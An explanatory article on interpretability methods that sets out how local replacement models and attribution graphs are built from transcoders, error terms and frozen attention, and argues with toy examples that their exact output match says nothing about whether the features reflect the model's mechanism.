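# Why exact output matching in local replacement models is not evidence of mechanism

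## What is a local replacement model, and what is it for?

A local replacement model is a rewritten version of a language model that reproduces the model's output on one particular prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, build it to find out how the model arrived at its answer. The raw parts of a network mostly mean nothing to a human reader, so the rewritten version replaces some of them with units that people can label. One unit might respond to the word "digital", and another might raise the probability of words that begin with D. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced local replacement models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They use them to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps that lead from the prompt to the next word.

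### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, the token's embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer holds an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Neither module overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the passage through layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalization:

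$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embeddings and all earlier updates. We can examine the terms of this sum to see why a late layer received the input it did.

Attention moves information from one token position to another. For each pair of positions, an attention head multiplies a query vector from the receiving position with a key vector from the sending position, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. They fix how much each position draws from itself and from every earlier position. What the head transports is a separate matter: it passes the sender's vector through two fixed matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$ (the output-value or OV part), and adds the weighted results to the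 stream at position $t$:

$$\Delta h_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

The pattern $A$ depends nonlinearly on the text, but for a fixed pattern the update is a linear function of the stream. Circuit tracing relies on this split throughout.

The MLP works on each position separately. In the classic design it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma$'s output are the layer's neurons. Most models also normalize the stream at several points, dividing it by a number (the normalization denominator) computed from the stream itself. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

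### Why researchers replace the MLP layers

Neurons would be the natural units for explaining an MLP, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It makes an MLP's inputs and outputs readable, but does not explain how the MLP computes one from the other.

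In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use surnames to illustrate why it is hard to trace features through an MLP. An experimenter might find that, on one prompt, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates another feature after it. The experimenter still wouldn't know whether English surnames would activate the same feature, or whether Polish surnames do so on every prompt, because the connection runs through many neurons whose nonlinearities act differently on each input. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP.

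A transcoder takes in the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Write $x$ for the vector that enters the MLP, $y$ for the vector that leaves it and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction. A per-layer transcoder computes

$$a = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is the input direction that one feature responds to, and $f$ sets weak or negative responses to zero. The second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the vector that one feature adds to the output when it is active. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ plus a penalty on activity, which pushes most entries of $a$ to zero. There are many more features than dimensions in the vector they describe. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer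 on the Qwen-3 family of open models.

As a result, the direct contribution of an early feature to a later one at the same position is the early feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder column with the later feature's encoder row. This dot product is the same for every prompt. People then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose logits it raises. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. They counted a feature as interpretable if the texts that activated it showed a recognizable pattern, so the result is more about what features respond to than what they do.

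Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. The sum in the second equation runs over all layers up to $\ell$, so features from several layers jointly reconstruct each MLP output. Cross-layer features reduce redundancy. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, and information must be amplified repeatedly to stay readable. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, whereas a single cross-layer feature can cover them all, which makes the graphs shorter. However, the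 design requires a separate decoder for every pair of source and target layers, and as Barez and colleagues point out, the number of parameters grows with the square of the model's depth. The largest CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* have 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. On a given prompt, about a hundred features are active at each token position.

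### From the replacement model to its local version

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by a trained CLT's reconstruction. It can be run as a language model, and its attention layers still compute their patterns from the residual stream they receive.

It is a poor stand-in for the original. The reconstruction at the first layer is slightly off, so the second layer receives a slightly wrong stream. The transcoder there has only ever seen streams from the original model during training, and on unfamiliar input it does worse. Errors compound in this way across the layers, and the attention patterns drift along with them. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model agrees with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to explain the original model, so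 they gave up generality and built a corrected version for one prompt at a time. The construction goes like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP at every token position.
2. Feed the recorded MLP inputs to the transcoder, which yields the feature activations and a reconstruction of each MLP output.
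3. At each layer and position, subtract the reconstruction from the true output. The difference is the error term, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$. Add it back as a constant.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, that is, hold them at their recorded values whatever happens to the stream.

The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and logits exactly match the original model's on the chosen prompt, for reasons given in the next section. "Local" means restricted to that prompt. As Hanna and Ameisen note, the error terms are specific to one input, so they would be the wrong constants to add on any other prompt.

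Steps 3 and 4 serve different purposes. The error terms make the output match the original model's. Freezing turns the attention patterns and normalization denominators into constants, so the only nonlinear operations left are the features' own thresholds. A researcher can then calculate the direct effect of one active feature on another exactly, as a single number. That number is exact only for the recorded attention patterns, and it leaves out any effect a feature has by changing which position a head attends to.

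The recipe also works without cross-layer features and outside language models. Hanna and Ameisen apply it with per-layer transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and where the construction fixes one denoising step along with the prompt.

### The attribution graph

With the direct effects in hand, the researcher can draw the local replacement model as a graph. It has four types of node.

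| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | a token of the prompt | no | yes |
| Feature | a transcoder feature active at one token position | yes | yes |
| Error | the error term at one layer and position | no | yes |
| Logit | a candidate for the next token | yes | no |

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

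Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight from the source to the target. To compute $w_{s \to t}$, one follows the decoder vectors of $s$ along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to the input of $t$, then takes the dot product with the encoder vector of $t$. Routes that pass through a third feature do not count towards this edge and appear in the graph as paths of several edges. Embedding and error nodes have no activation, so their own vectors replace the scaled decoder vectors. In practice, one backward pass through the frozen network gives all the edges into a target. Hanna and Ameisen report that computing a whole graph takes seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two on the one with 14 billion.

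The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that it has before the threshold applies:

$$u_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

If a transcoder has bias terms, they enter as one more constant. Suppose a feature receives 2.0 from an earlier feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 0.7 from a token embedding, −0.6 from a second feature that inhibits it, and 0.9 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 3.0, so with a threshold of 1 the feature is active at 3.0. A reader of the graph can trace the 2.0 back through the first feature and its sources to the tokens of the prompt. The 0.9 can't be traced back this way, because error nodes have no inputs. They also have no labels, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) calls them "opaque", in contrast to paths through features, which can be inspected.

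Full graphs are too large to read, with millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune them to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, then manually group the remaining features with similar roles into what they call supernodes.

Their introductory example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorized its acronym. "DAG" is a single token in this model's vocabulary, so the graph explains one prediction. The graph's three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym ("say D_", "say _A"), then to a "say DAG" feature and the "DAG" logit. Attention heads carry the information from the word's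 position to the end of the prompt. Other features, which activate when the text is in the middle of an acronym or already includes the N, also raise the logit.

Some supernodes combine features that differ from one another. Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D matters here. "Say D_" contains six features and "say _A" contains one. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed.

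A graph like this is a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer, in this case that it assembles the acronym from initials by parallel routes. Researchers then try to confirm the hypothesis by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. In another case, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs, they found features for "accountant" that feed into the choice of "an" over "a", which they take as evidence that the model plans ahead.

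### Where the method came from

The parts of a local replacement model predate *Circuit Tracing*. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues traced transcoder features through attention heads by treating the attention scores on the prompt as fixed. Error terms came from work on sparse autoencoders. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Samuel Marks and colleagues' 2024 work on sparse feature circuits added the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the graph as an extra node, to keep the contribution the features had missed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders with fixed attention scores and included the errors in the graph as "uninterpretable leaf nodes", but removed them before searching for a circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025) combined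 cross-layer features, frozen attention patterns and denominators, and error nodes that stay in the graph. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) then provided an open-source implementation that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

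## Why do its outputs match the original model exactly?

The match follows from the definition of the error term as the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. The local replacement model adds both the reconstruction and the error term to the residual stream, and together they make the true output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + (y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}) = y^{\ell}$$

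The reconstruction cancels, so the stream receives the original MLP output whether the transcoder came close to it or nowhere near it.

Researchers compute the error terms once, from a recorded run of the original model. These terms are the right corrections only if the local replacement model's residual stream matches the recorded one, because its features read that stream to produce their reconstructions. If the stream drifted, as it does in the uncorrected replacement model, the reconstructions would change and the stored error terms would no longer correct them. An induction over the layers shows that the stream can't drift.

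### The proof

The residual stream after layer $\ell$ is $h_\ell$ in the original model's run on the prompt and $\tilde{h}_\ell$ in the local replacement model.

1. Both models start from the same token embeddings, so $\tilde{h}_0 = h_0$.
2. Suppose the streams agree after every layer before $\ell$. The attention module of layer $\ell$ then receives the same vectors as in the original run. It applies the recorded attention pattern and the same $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices, so it adds the same update.
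3. The MLP input at layer $\ell$ is therefore the recorded $x^\ell$, and the features that read it take their recorded activations. A CLT's reconstruction also draws on features from earlier layers, but those read streams that agree by assumption. The reconstruction is the same $\hat{y}^\ell$ that the researchers subtracted from the true output.
4. Adding $e^\ell$ gives $y^\ell$, and so $\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell$.

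If the residual streams of the two models match before a layer, they also match after it, so the match continues through the last layer. The final normalization and the unembedding matrix then act on the same vector and return the same logits, up to rounding error. Every quantity that the two models have in common matches, but the feature activations can't be compared because the original model has none.

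The transcoder matters only in step 3, and the proof needs just one thing from it: that its reconstruction is a fixed function of the MLP inputs up to that layer,

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = g^{\ell}(x^1, \dots, x^\ell)$$

The same inputs then give the same output, because the error term adds back the difference between $g$'s output and the original's. This holds even if $g$ is untrained, its features are not sparse, and their labels are wrong.

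The logits match exactly for any transcoder $g$, because the error term adds back the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. If the transcoder always outputs zero, no features are active and each error term equals the whole MLP output. If its weights are random, its reconstruction is noise, and the error term will usually have a larger norm than the true output because it has to cancel the noise as well as supply that output. The logits would also match with a transcoder trained on a different language model whose vectors have the same width, although its features would describe how that other model encodes its concepts.

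Ameisen and colleagues build separate graphs from CLT features, per-layer transcoder features, and the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. Without error terms, the three replacement models differ in how often they predict the same next token as the original. Their local versions cannot differ in this, because the error terms give all of them the original's logits.

A local replacement model's error terms include an adjustable constant for every value that the transcoder could get wrong. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, has 28 layers and vectors with 3,072 entries. For a ten-token prompt, a local replacement model would store 28 × 10 × 3,072 error values, or about 860,000, which is as many numbers as the MLP layers output on that prompt.

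### A two-layer example

Consider a toy model with one token position, no attention, and a residual stream of two numbers. Each MLP has a single neuron.

- The neuron in layer 1 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two entries of the stream, and writes that value times (0, 2).
- The neuron in layer 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$ and writes that value times (1, 1).
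- At the end, the model divides the stream by its length and multiplies by 10. The two resulting numbers are the logits for "no" and "yes".

For the embedding (2, 1), the first neuron has the value 1 and the stream becomes (2, 3). The second neuron also has the value 1, and the stream becomes (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so the logits are (6, 8) and the model answers "yes".

We now give each layer a transcoder with a single feature, chosen without regard to what the neurons do. The layer 1 feature reads the second entry of the stream and writes its activation times (3, 0). The layer 2 feature reads the first entry and writes its activation times (0, −2). On the recorded inputs, their reconstructions are (3, 0) and (0, −4), while the true outputs are (0, 2) and (1, 1). The error terms are therefore (−3, 2) and (1, 5).

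| | Original model | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Written by layer 1 | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) + (−3, 2) = (0, 2) |
| Stream after layer 1 | (2, 3) | (5, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Written by layer 2 | (1, 1) | (0, −10) | (0, −4) + (1, 5) = (1, 1) |
| Stream after layer 2 | (3, 4) | (5, −9) | (3, 4) |
| Denominator | 5 | 10.3 | 5 |
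| Logits for "no", "yes" | (6, 8) | (4.9, −8.7) | (6, 8) |

The transcoder is useless without error terms, and the model that uses it answers "no" by a wide margin. Adding the error terms corrects the transcoder's output, so the logits match the original model's exactly.

It also has a well-formed attribution graph. The layer 2 feature's pre-activation of 2 is the sum of 2 from the embedding, 3 from the layer 1 feature and −3 from the first error node. The "yes" logit of 8 is the sum of 2 from the embedding, 0 from the layer 1 feature, −8 from the layer 2 feature, and 4 and 10 from the two error nodes. Someone who read only the feature nodes would conclude that the first feature excites the second, which then strongly suppresses "yes". The original model has no such mechanism. Its first MLP adds 4 to the "yes" logit and its second adds 2. The edges add up in this graph just as they do in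 a good one, so exact logits do not distinguish the two.

### What the error terms do and what freezing does

The error terms alone make the outputs match. With them in place, freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators changes nothing on the unperturbed prompt. In step 2 of the proof, the attention module applied the recorded pattern. Recomputing the pattern would give the same result, because a head computes its pattern from the residual stream, and the stream is the recorded one. The same holds for the normalization denominators.

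Freezing alone, however, does not make the outputs match. The toy model shows all four combinations. The last column gives the logits after doubling both entries of the final stream just before the normalization.

| Error terms | Denominator | Logits on the prompt | Logits after doubling the final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | recomputed | (4.9, −8.7) | (4.9, −8.7) |
| no | frozen at 5 | (10, −18) | (20, −36) |
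| yes | recomputed | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| yes | frozen at 5 | (6, 8) | (12, 16) |

When the stream doubles, so does its length, so the original model gives (6, 8) in both cases. The frozen version keeps dividing by 5, so its logits double. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization is one reason perturbations in their local replacement models can have effects of the wrong size, even when the direction is about right.

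Researchers accept this cost because freezing reduces the direct effect of one feature on another to a single number. Suppose a feature at position $j$ writes a vector $d$ to the stream with strength $\delta$, and a head carries it to position $t$. With a frozen pattern, the head's update at $t$ changes by

$$\delta \, A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, d$$

which is proportional to $\delta$. If the head recomputed its pattern, $\delta$ would also alter $A_{t,j}$ and the attention paid to every other position, through the softmax. The effect would then depend on how large $\delta$ is and on whatever else is in the stream, and no single edge weight could express it.

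Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge weights with a backward pass through the original model, so they don't need the local replacement model for this step. They put stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which means these values are treated as constants when derivatives are computed. The activations and logits in the graph are therefore the original model's own, and the rewriting affects only the derivatives.

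Error terms also alter how the local replacement model responds to changes in the input, because they stay constant. If the embedding in the toy model changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), the original's final stream is (5, 7) and it still answers "yes". The local replacement model built for (2, 1) ends with (4, 2) and answers "no". Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. This comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at the chosen point, whereas the construction guarantees only the value.

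### Exact rewritings without error terms

Error terms are one way to match the original model's output exactly. Another is to freeze every nonlinearity in the model, including those inside the MLP layers, which reproduces the output on the given prompt without a transcoder or error terms.

James Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, does this for whole language models. He starts from the fact that each nonlinear operation in a modern transformer is a multiplier that depends on the input, times the input: $A(x) \cdot x$. The Swish function, which some models use in their MLP layers, is $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$. Normalization is $x$ times one over a denominator. In attention, the softmax weights are the multiplier and the value vectors carry $x$. Golden holds each multiplier at the value it took in the original run, which leaves only linear operations.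 Since linear operations chained together are again linear, the model's final vector $y^*$, from which it predicts the next token, becomes a sum with one matrix per input token:

$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J^{+}_i(x^*)\, x^*_i$$

Here $x^*_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $J^{+}_i$ is the derivative of the output with all multipliers treated as constants, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. The recipe requires that the model's linear layers have no added constants (biases), which is true of many open models.

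Golden demonstrated the method on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and on a few others such as Phi 4 and OLMo 2. In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error (the length of the discrepancy divided by the length of the output vector) was below $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error. As a baseline he tried the ordinary Jacobian, without any freezing, and it gave a result far from the output.

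The toy model can be treated in the same way. Both neurons are switched on for the embedding (2, 1), and the denominator is 5. With the neurons held on and the denominator held at 5, the whole model becomes one matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 6 & -4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This description has no features, error terms or intermediate steps, but its logits match the original model's as exactly as the local replacement model's do.

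As with the local replacement model, the match holds at only one point. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance away in embedding space, and he recomputes it for every input sequence. A single Swish function (with $\beta = 1$) shows why. At $x = 1$ its value is 0.73, so the frozen version is the line $0.73x$. The two agree at $x = 1$, but the true slope there is 0.93. At $x = 2$ the function is 1.76 and the line is 1.46.

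Golden uses the matrices to interpret predictions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Qwen 3 14B continues with "only", he decodes the dominant directions of the matrices at successive layers into words, and from about layer 25 on he finds "bridge", "highway" and "exit". He also takes the matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and mixes its output into the processing of unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continues "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He regards this as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. The support is modest, since he calls the results a pilot and shows one example for each of three models, but the steering could have failed, unlike the numerical match.

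### Keeping the forward pass and changing the gradient

The stop-gradients that Ameisen and colleagues and Golden rely on don't change the forward pass, which computes the output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this approach into an attribution rule for estimating how much each component of a model contributes to an answer. The standard way to measure this, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its value from a different prompt, runs the model again, and measures how far the answer shifts. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the shift with less computation by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the answer. RelP (relevance patching) keeps that formula but replaces the gradient with one that follows hand-chosen rules.

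Most of the rules are the familiar ones: treat the attention weights, the normalization denominator and the nonlinear factor in the activation function as constants. The half-rule is new here. It applies where a model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as the gated MLP layers of many recent models do:

$$0.5\,\big(x \odot g(x)\big) + 0.5\,\big[x \odot g(x)\big]_{\text{const}}$$

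The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the brackets mark a part that the backward pass treats as constant. The two halves add up to $x \odot g(x)$, so the forward value is unchanged, but the gradient drops by half. Halving the gradient avoids double counting. For example, if the factors are 3 and 2, the product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its full gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. After halving, each gets 3, and the credits add up to the output of 6.

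All of these rules leave the forward pass unchanged, so exact outputs can't help anyone choose among them, or between RelP and ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to compare RelP and ordinary gradients against activation patching. They used 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives another something and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the activation patching results had a correlation of 0.006 with the estimates from ordinary gradients and 0.956 with those from RelP.

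*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to individual neurons, so it traces circuits without a transcoder. An MLP's output is exactly its neuron activations times the output matrix, so there is no error term to add. The paper's replacement model for Llama 3.1 8B freezes the normalization denominators, the attention patterns and the nonlinear factor in the neurons' activation function, and it halves the gradient at multiplications. All these changes occur in the backward pass.

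They tested the resulting circuits on the original model using subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by RelP score on 300 training pairs of sentences per task, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activation. On 40 held-out pairs, keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Setting only those neurons to their average activation nearly eliminated the preference. With integrated gradients, an older attribution method that took ten backward passes in their setup where RelP takes one, they needed more neurons for the same result. So the choice of gradient rule affected which neurons they found, although the forward pass was the same throughout.

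In *ADAG*, a follow-up paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw attribution graphs from such circuits. The only nodes are input tokens, neurons and output logits, so no influence can come from error nodes. However, the units are raw neurons, whose mixed meanings were the reason for training transcoders. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests, but they don't interpret them one at a time either. *ADAG* groups neurons that respond to similar parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the output, then has language models write and score a description of each group.

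## Does the exact match count as evidence about mechanism?

No. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false, and a local replacement model matches the original's output whether or not its features describe how the original works. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that the features are the steps by which the original model reaches its answer, and $E$ for the observation that the logits match:

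$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The proof in the previous section doesn't use $H$, so both probabilities are one, rounding error aside, and so is their ratio. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on $H$ after the observation are the odds before it times this likelihood ratio, so the match leaves them unchanged. A researcher who gave the features a 30% chance of being right before checking the logits should still give them 30% afterwards.

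A test that wrong features would often fail provides stronger evidence. Suppose a graph implies that suppressing a certain feature will change the original model's answer, and that such predictions come true 80% of the time when the features are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong (numbers invented for illustration). The likelihood ratio is then 4, so one successful prediction raises the researcher's confidence that the features are right from 30% to 63%.

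The two-layer toy model from the previous section illustrates the same point without probabilities. Its "yes" logit is 8, which the table splits into contributions under each of three transcoders: one whose features copy the model's two neurons, the arbitrary one used before, and one that always outputs zero.

| Transcoder | Embedding | Layer 1 feature | Layer 2 feature | Error nodes | "Yes" logit |
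|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the neurons | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Arbitrary | 2 | 0 | −8 | 14 | 8 |
| Always zero | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

A reader would conclude from the first transcoder that layer 2 promotes "yes", and from the second that it strongly suppresses "yes". Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell which transcoder produced it.

### A regression with as many parameters as data points

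The same problem arises in statistics with saturated models, which have as many parameters as there are data points. Suppose three students study for one, two and three hours and score 52, 61 and 58. A quadratic has three parameters, and the curve $31 + 27h - 6h^2$, where $h$ is the number of hours, fits these scores exactly. It also predicts a score of −23 for six hours of study. The exact fit is not evidence that scores follow a quadratic, because a quadratic can fit any three scores at these hours.

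A local replacement model resembles a slightly different regression, one that combines a fixed theory with a separate correction for each student. For example, the theory could be that scores start at 100 and fall by 20 points with every hour of study. It predicts 80, 60 and 40, and corrections of −28, +1 and +18 make it match the data exactly. A theory in which studying helps would match equally well with other corrections. The error terms act as these corrections, since there is one for every number that the MLP layers output on the prompt.

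The comparison is imperfect because researchers train the transcoder on a large body of other text and fit only the error terms to the prompt in question. The transcoder may therefore be good, just as the theory that studying helps may be true, but the output would match exactly even if the transcoder were poor.

The match also can't count as a successful prediction, because researchers know the original model's answer before they build the local replacement model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a related objection to attribution graphs built with a different method, which splits a network's weights into components. Nobody can compute the network's output from such a graph without access to the network itself. The paper therefore treats its own explanations as incomplete, and says a full one would be an end-to-end algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's.

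### What the match does establish

The match is good evidence that the code is correct. If a programmer adds an error term at the wrong token position, or stores a normalization denominator for the wrong layer, the logits will usually come out wrong. *DifFRACT* uses the match this way. The paper calls its local replacement model exact "by construction" and then measures how far rounding error makes it drift. On 512 prompts, the researchers substituted the local model at one of the image generator's four denoising steps and compared the final result with the original's. Mean cosine similarity was 0.985 for substitution at the first step and 1.000 at the last. They attribute the drift to low-precision arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the result, and to later steps that amplify small differences.

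Even as a check on code, the match misses some bugs. If a programmer loads the transcoder for layer 5 at layer 6, both when computing the error terms and when running the local model, the error terms make up the difference and the logits still match. When *DifFRACT*'s code computes the edges of a graph, it returns the stored MLP output instead of running the transcoder. By definition, that output equals the transcoder's output plus the error term.

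The match also means that the contributions in an unpruned graph add up to the model's real logits. A contribution of 2 to a logit of 8 is a quarter of what the original model computed, whereas in the uncorrected replacement model it would be a share of some other number. Exact totals also provide a baseline for measuring what pruning removes. In *DifFRACT*, the contributions to a feature add up exactly before pruning, apart from a known constant, and pruning with the default settings increases the average relative error by about 4 percentage points.

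In a local replacement model, every feature is computed from the original model's activations, so errors don't compound as they do in the uncorrected replacement model. When *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studies at all four steps without corrections, the mean similarity to the original model's result fell to 0.78. With the error terms in place, a graph lists a feature as active only if the original model's residual stream contained that feature's input direction strongly enough to pass the threshold. But the threshold and the decoder belong to the transcoder, so this doesn't show whether anything in the original model responds to that direction.

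### What the builders of the method claim

Ameisen and colleagues don't present the match as evidence of mechanism. Right after reporting it, they warn that it "does not guarantee" that the two models use the same mechanisms. They propose to measure the difference by perturbing both models and comparing their responses, and they call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. They concede the same point in their comparison with a Taylor approximation.

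The researchers rely on interventions for evidence that a graph is right. In their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", one path works out the final digit while others estimate the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the final digit of 6 + 6. The model answered 91, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits. These results bear on the hypothesis because they could have come out differently. Across prompts, the researchers describe the effects of perturbations as generally consistent with their graphs in direction and kind, with some deviations.

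The researchers also found that the uncorrected replacement model agrees with the original model on about half of the test prompts. To filter out easy cases, they kept only prompts that the original model answers correctly with less than 80% confidence. This agreement rate is also informative, because the construction doesn't guarantee it and it varies with the size and type of transcoder.

Barez and colleagues also note that cross-layer transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so a circuit found with them may cover only part of the mechanism. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* separates whether a replacement can substitute for the original computation from the question of mechanism, which it says requires further tests. An error-corrected match doesn't show even that the features can substitute for the original computation, because they never have to reproduce the output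 without the correction.

### Where the mistaken reading appears in print

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, apply the method to Gemma 3 4B, Google's open model for images and text. They state that each feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and that this yields "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. The sum is exact only if it includes the error nodes. Yang and colleagues add error nodes when they introduce their transcoders, but their list of the graph's nodes has only token embeddings, active features and output logits. Including the error nodes still wouldn't make the sum a complete explanation, because the arbitrary transcoder in the toy model has a complete sum too.

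Yang and colleagues support their case with experiments as well as the exact match. They change feature activations, transplant parts of one circuit into another, and look at how the output changes. These experiments can fail, so they are better evidence than the match. However, Yang and colleagues ran them on the model with transcoders in place and judged the results qualitatively. The experiments therefore show how the replacement model responds, and the original model may respond differently.

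*WASD* (2026), which looks for small sets of neurons sufficient to produce a given behaviour, contains a milder version of the same reading. It describes the replacement model as an approximation, but then introduces the attribution graph, without qualification, as a representation of "the computation performed by the model on a given prompt". The graph directly represents only the computation of the local replacement model.

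*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case. The researchers trace transcoder features in Qwen-3 models as the models extract facts about a user from conversations, decide whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and answer questions from the store. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they found features that matter for the decision about stored facts but none that matter for extracting facts or answering questions. A poor transcoder could explain that absence. To exclude this, they report that the replacement model's most likely token matches the original's in 98.7% of cases, "ruling out decomposition quality as an explanation".

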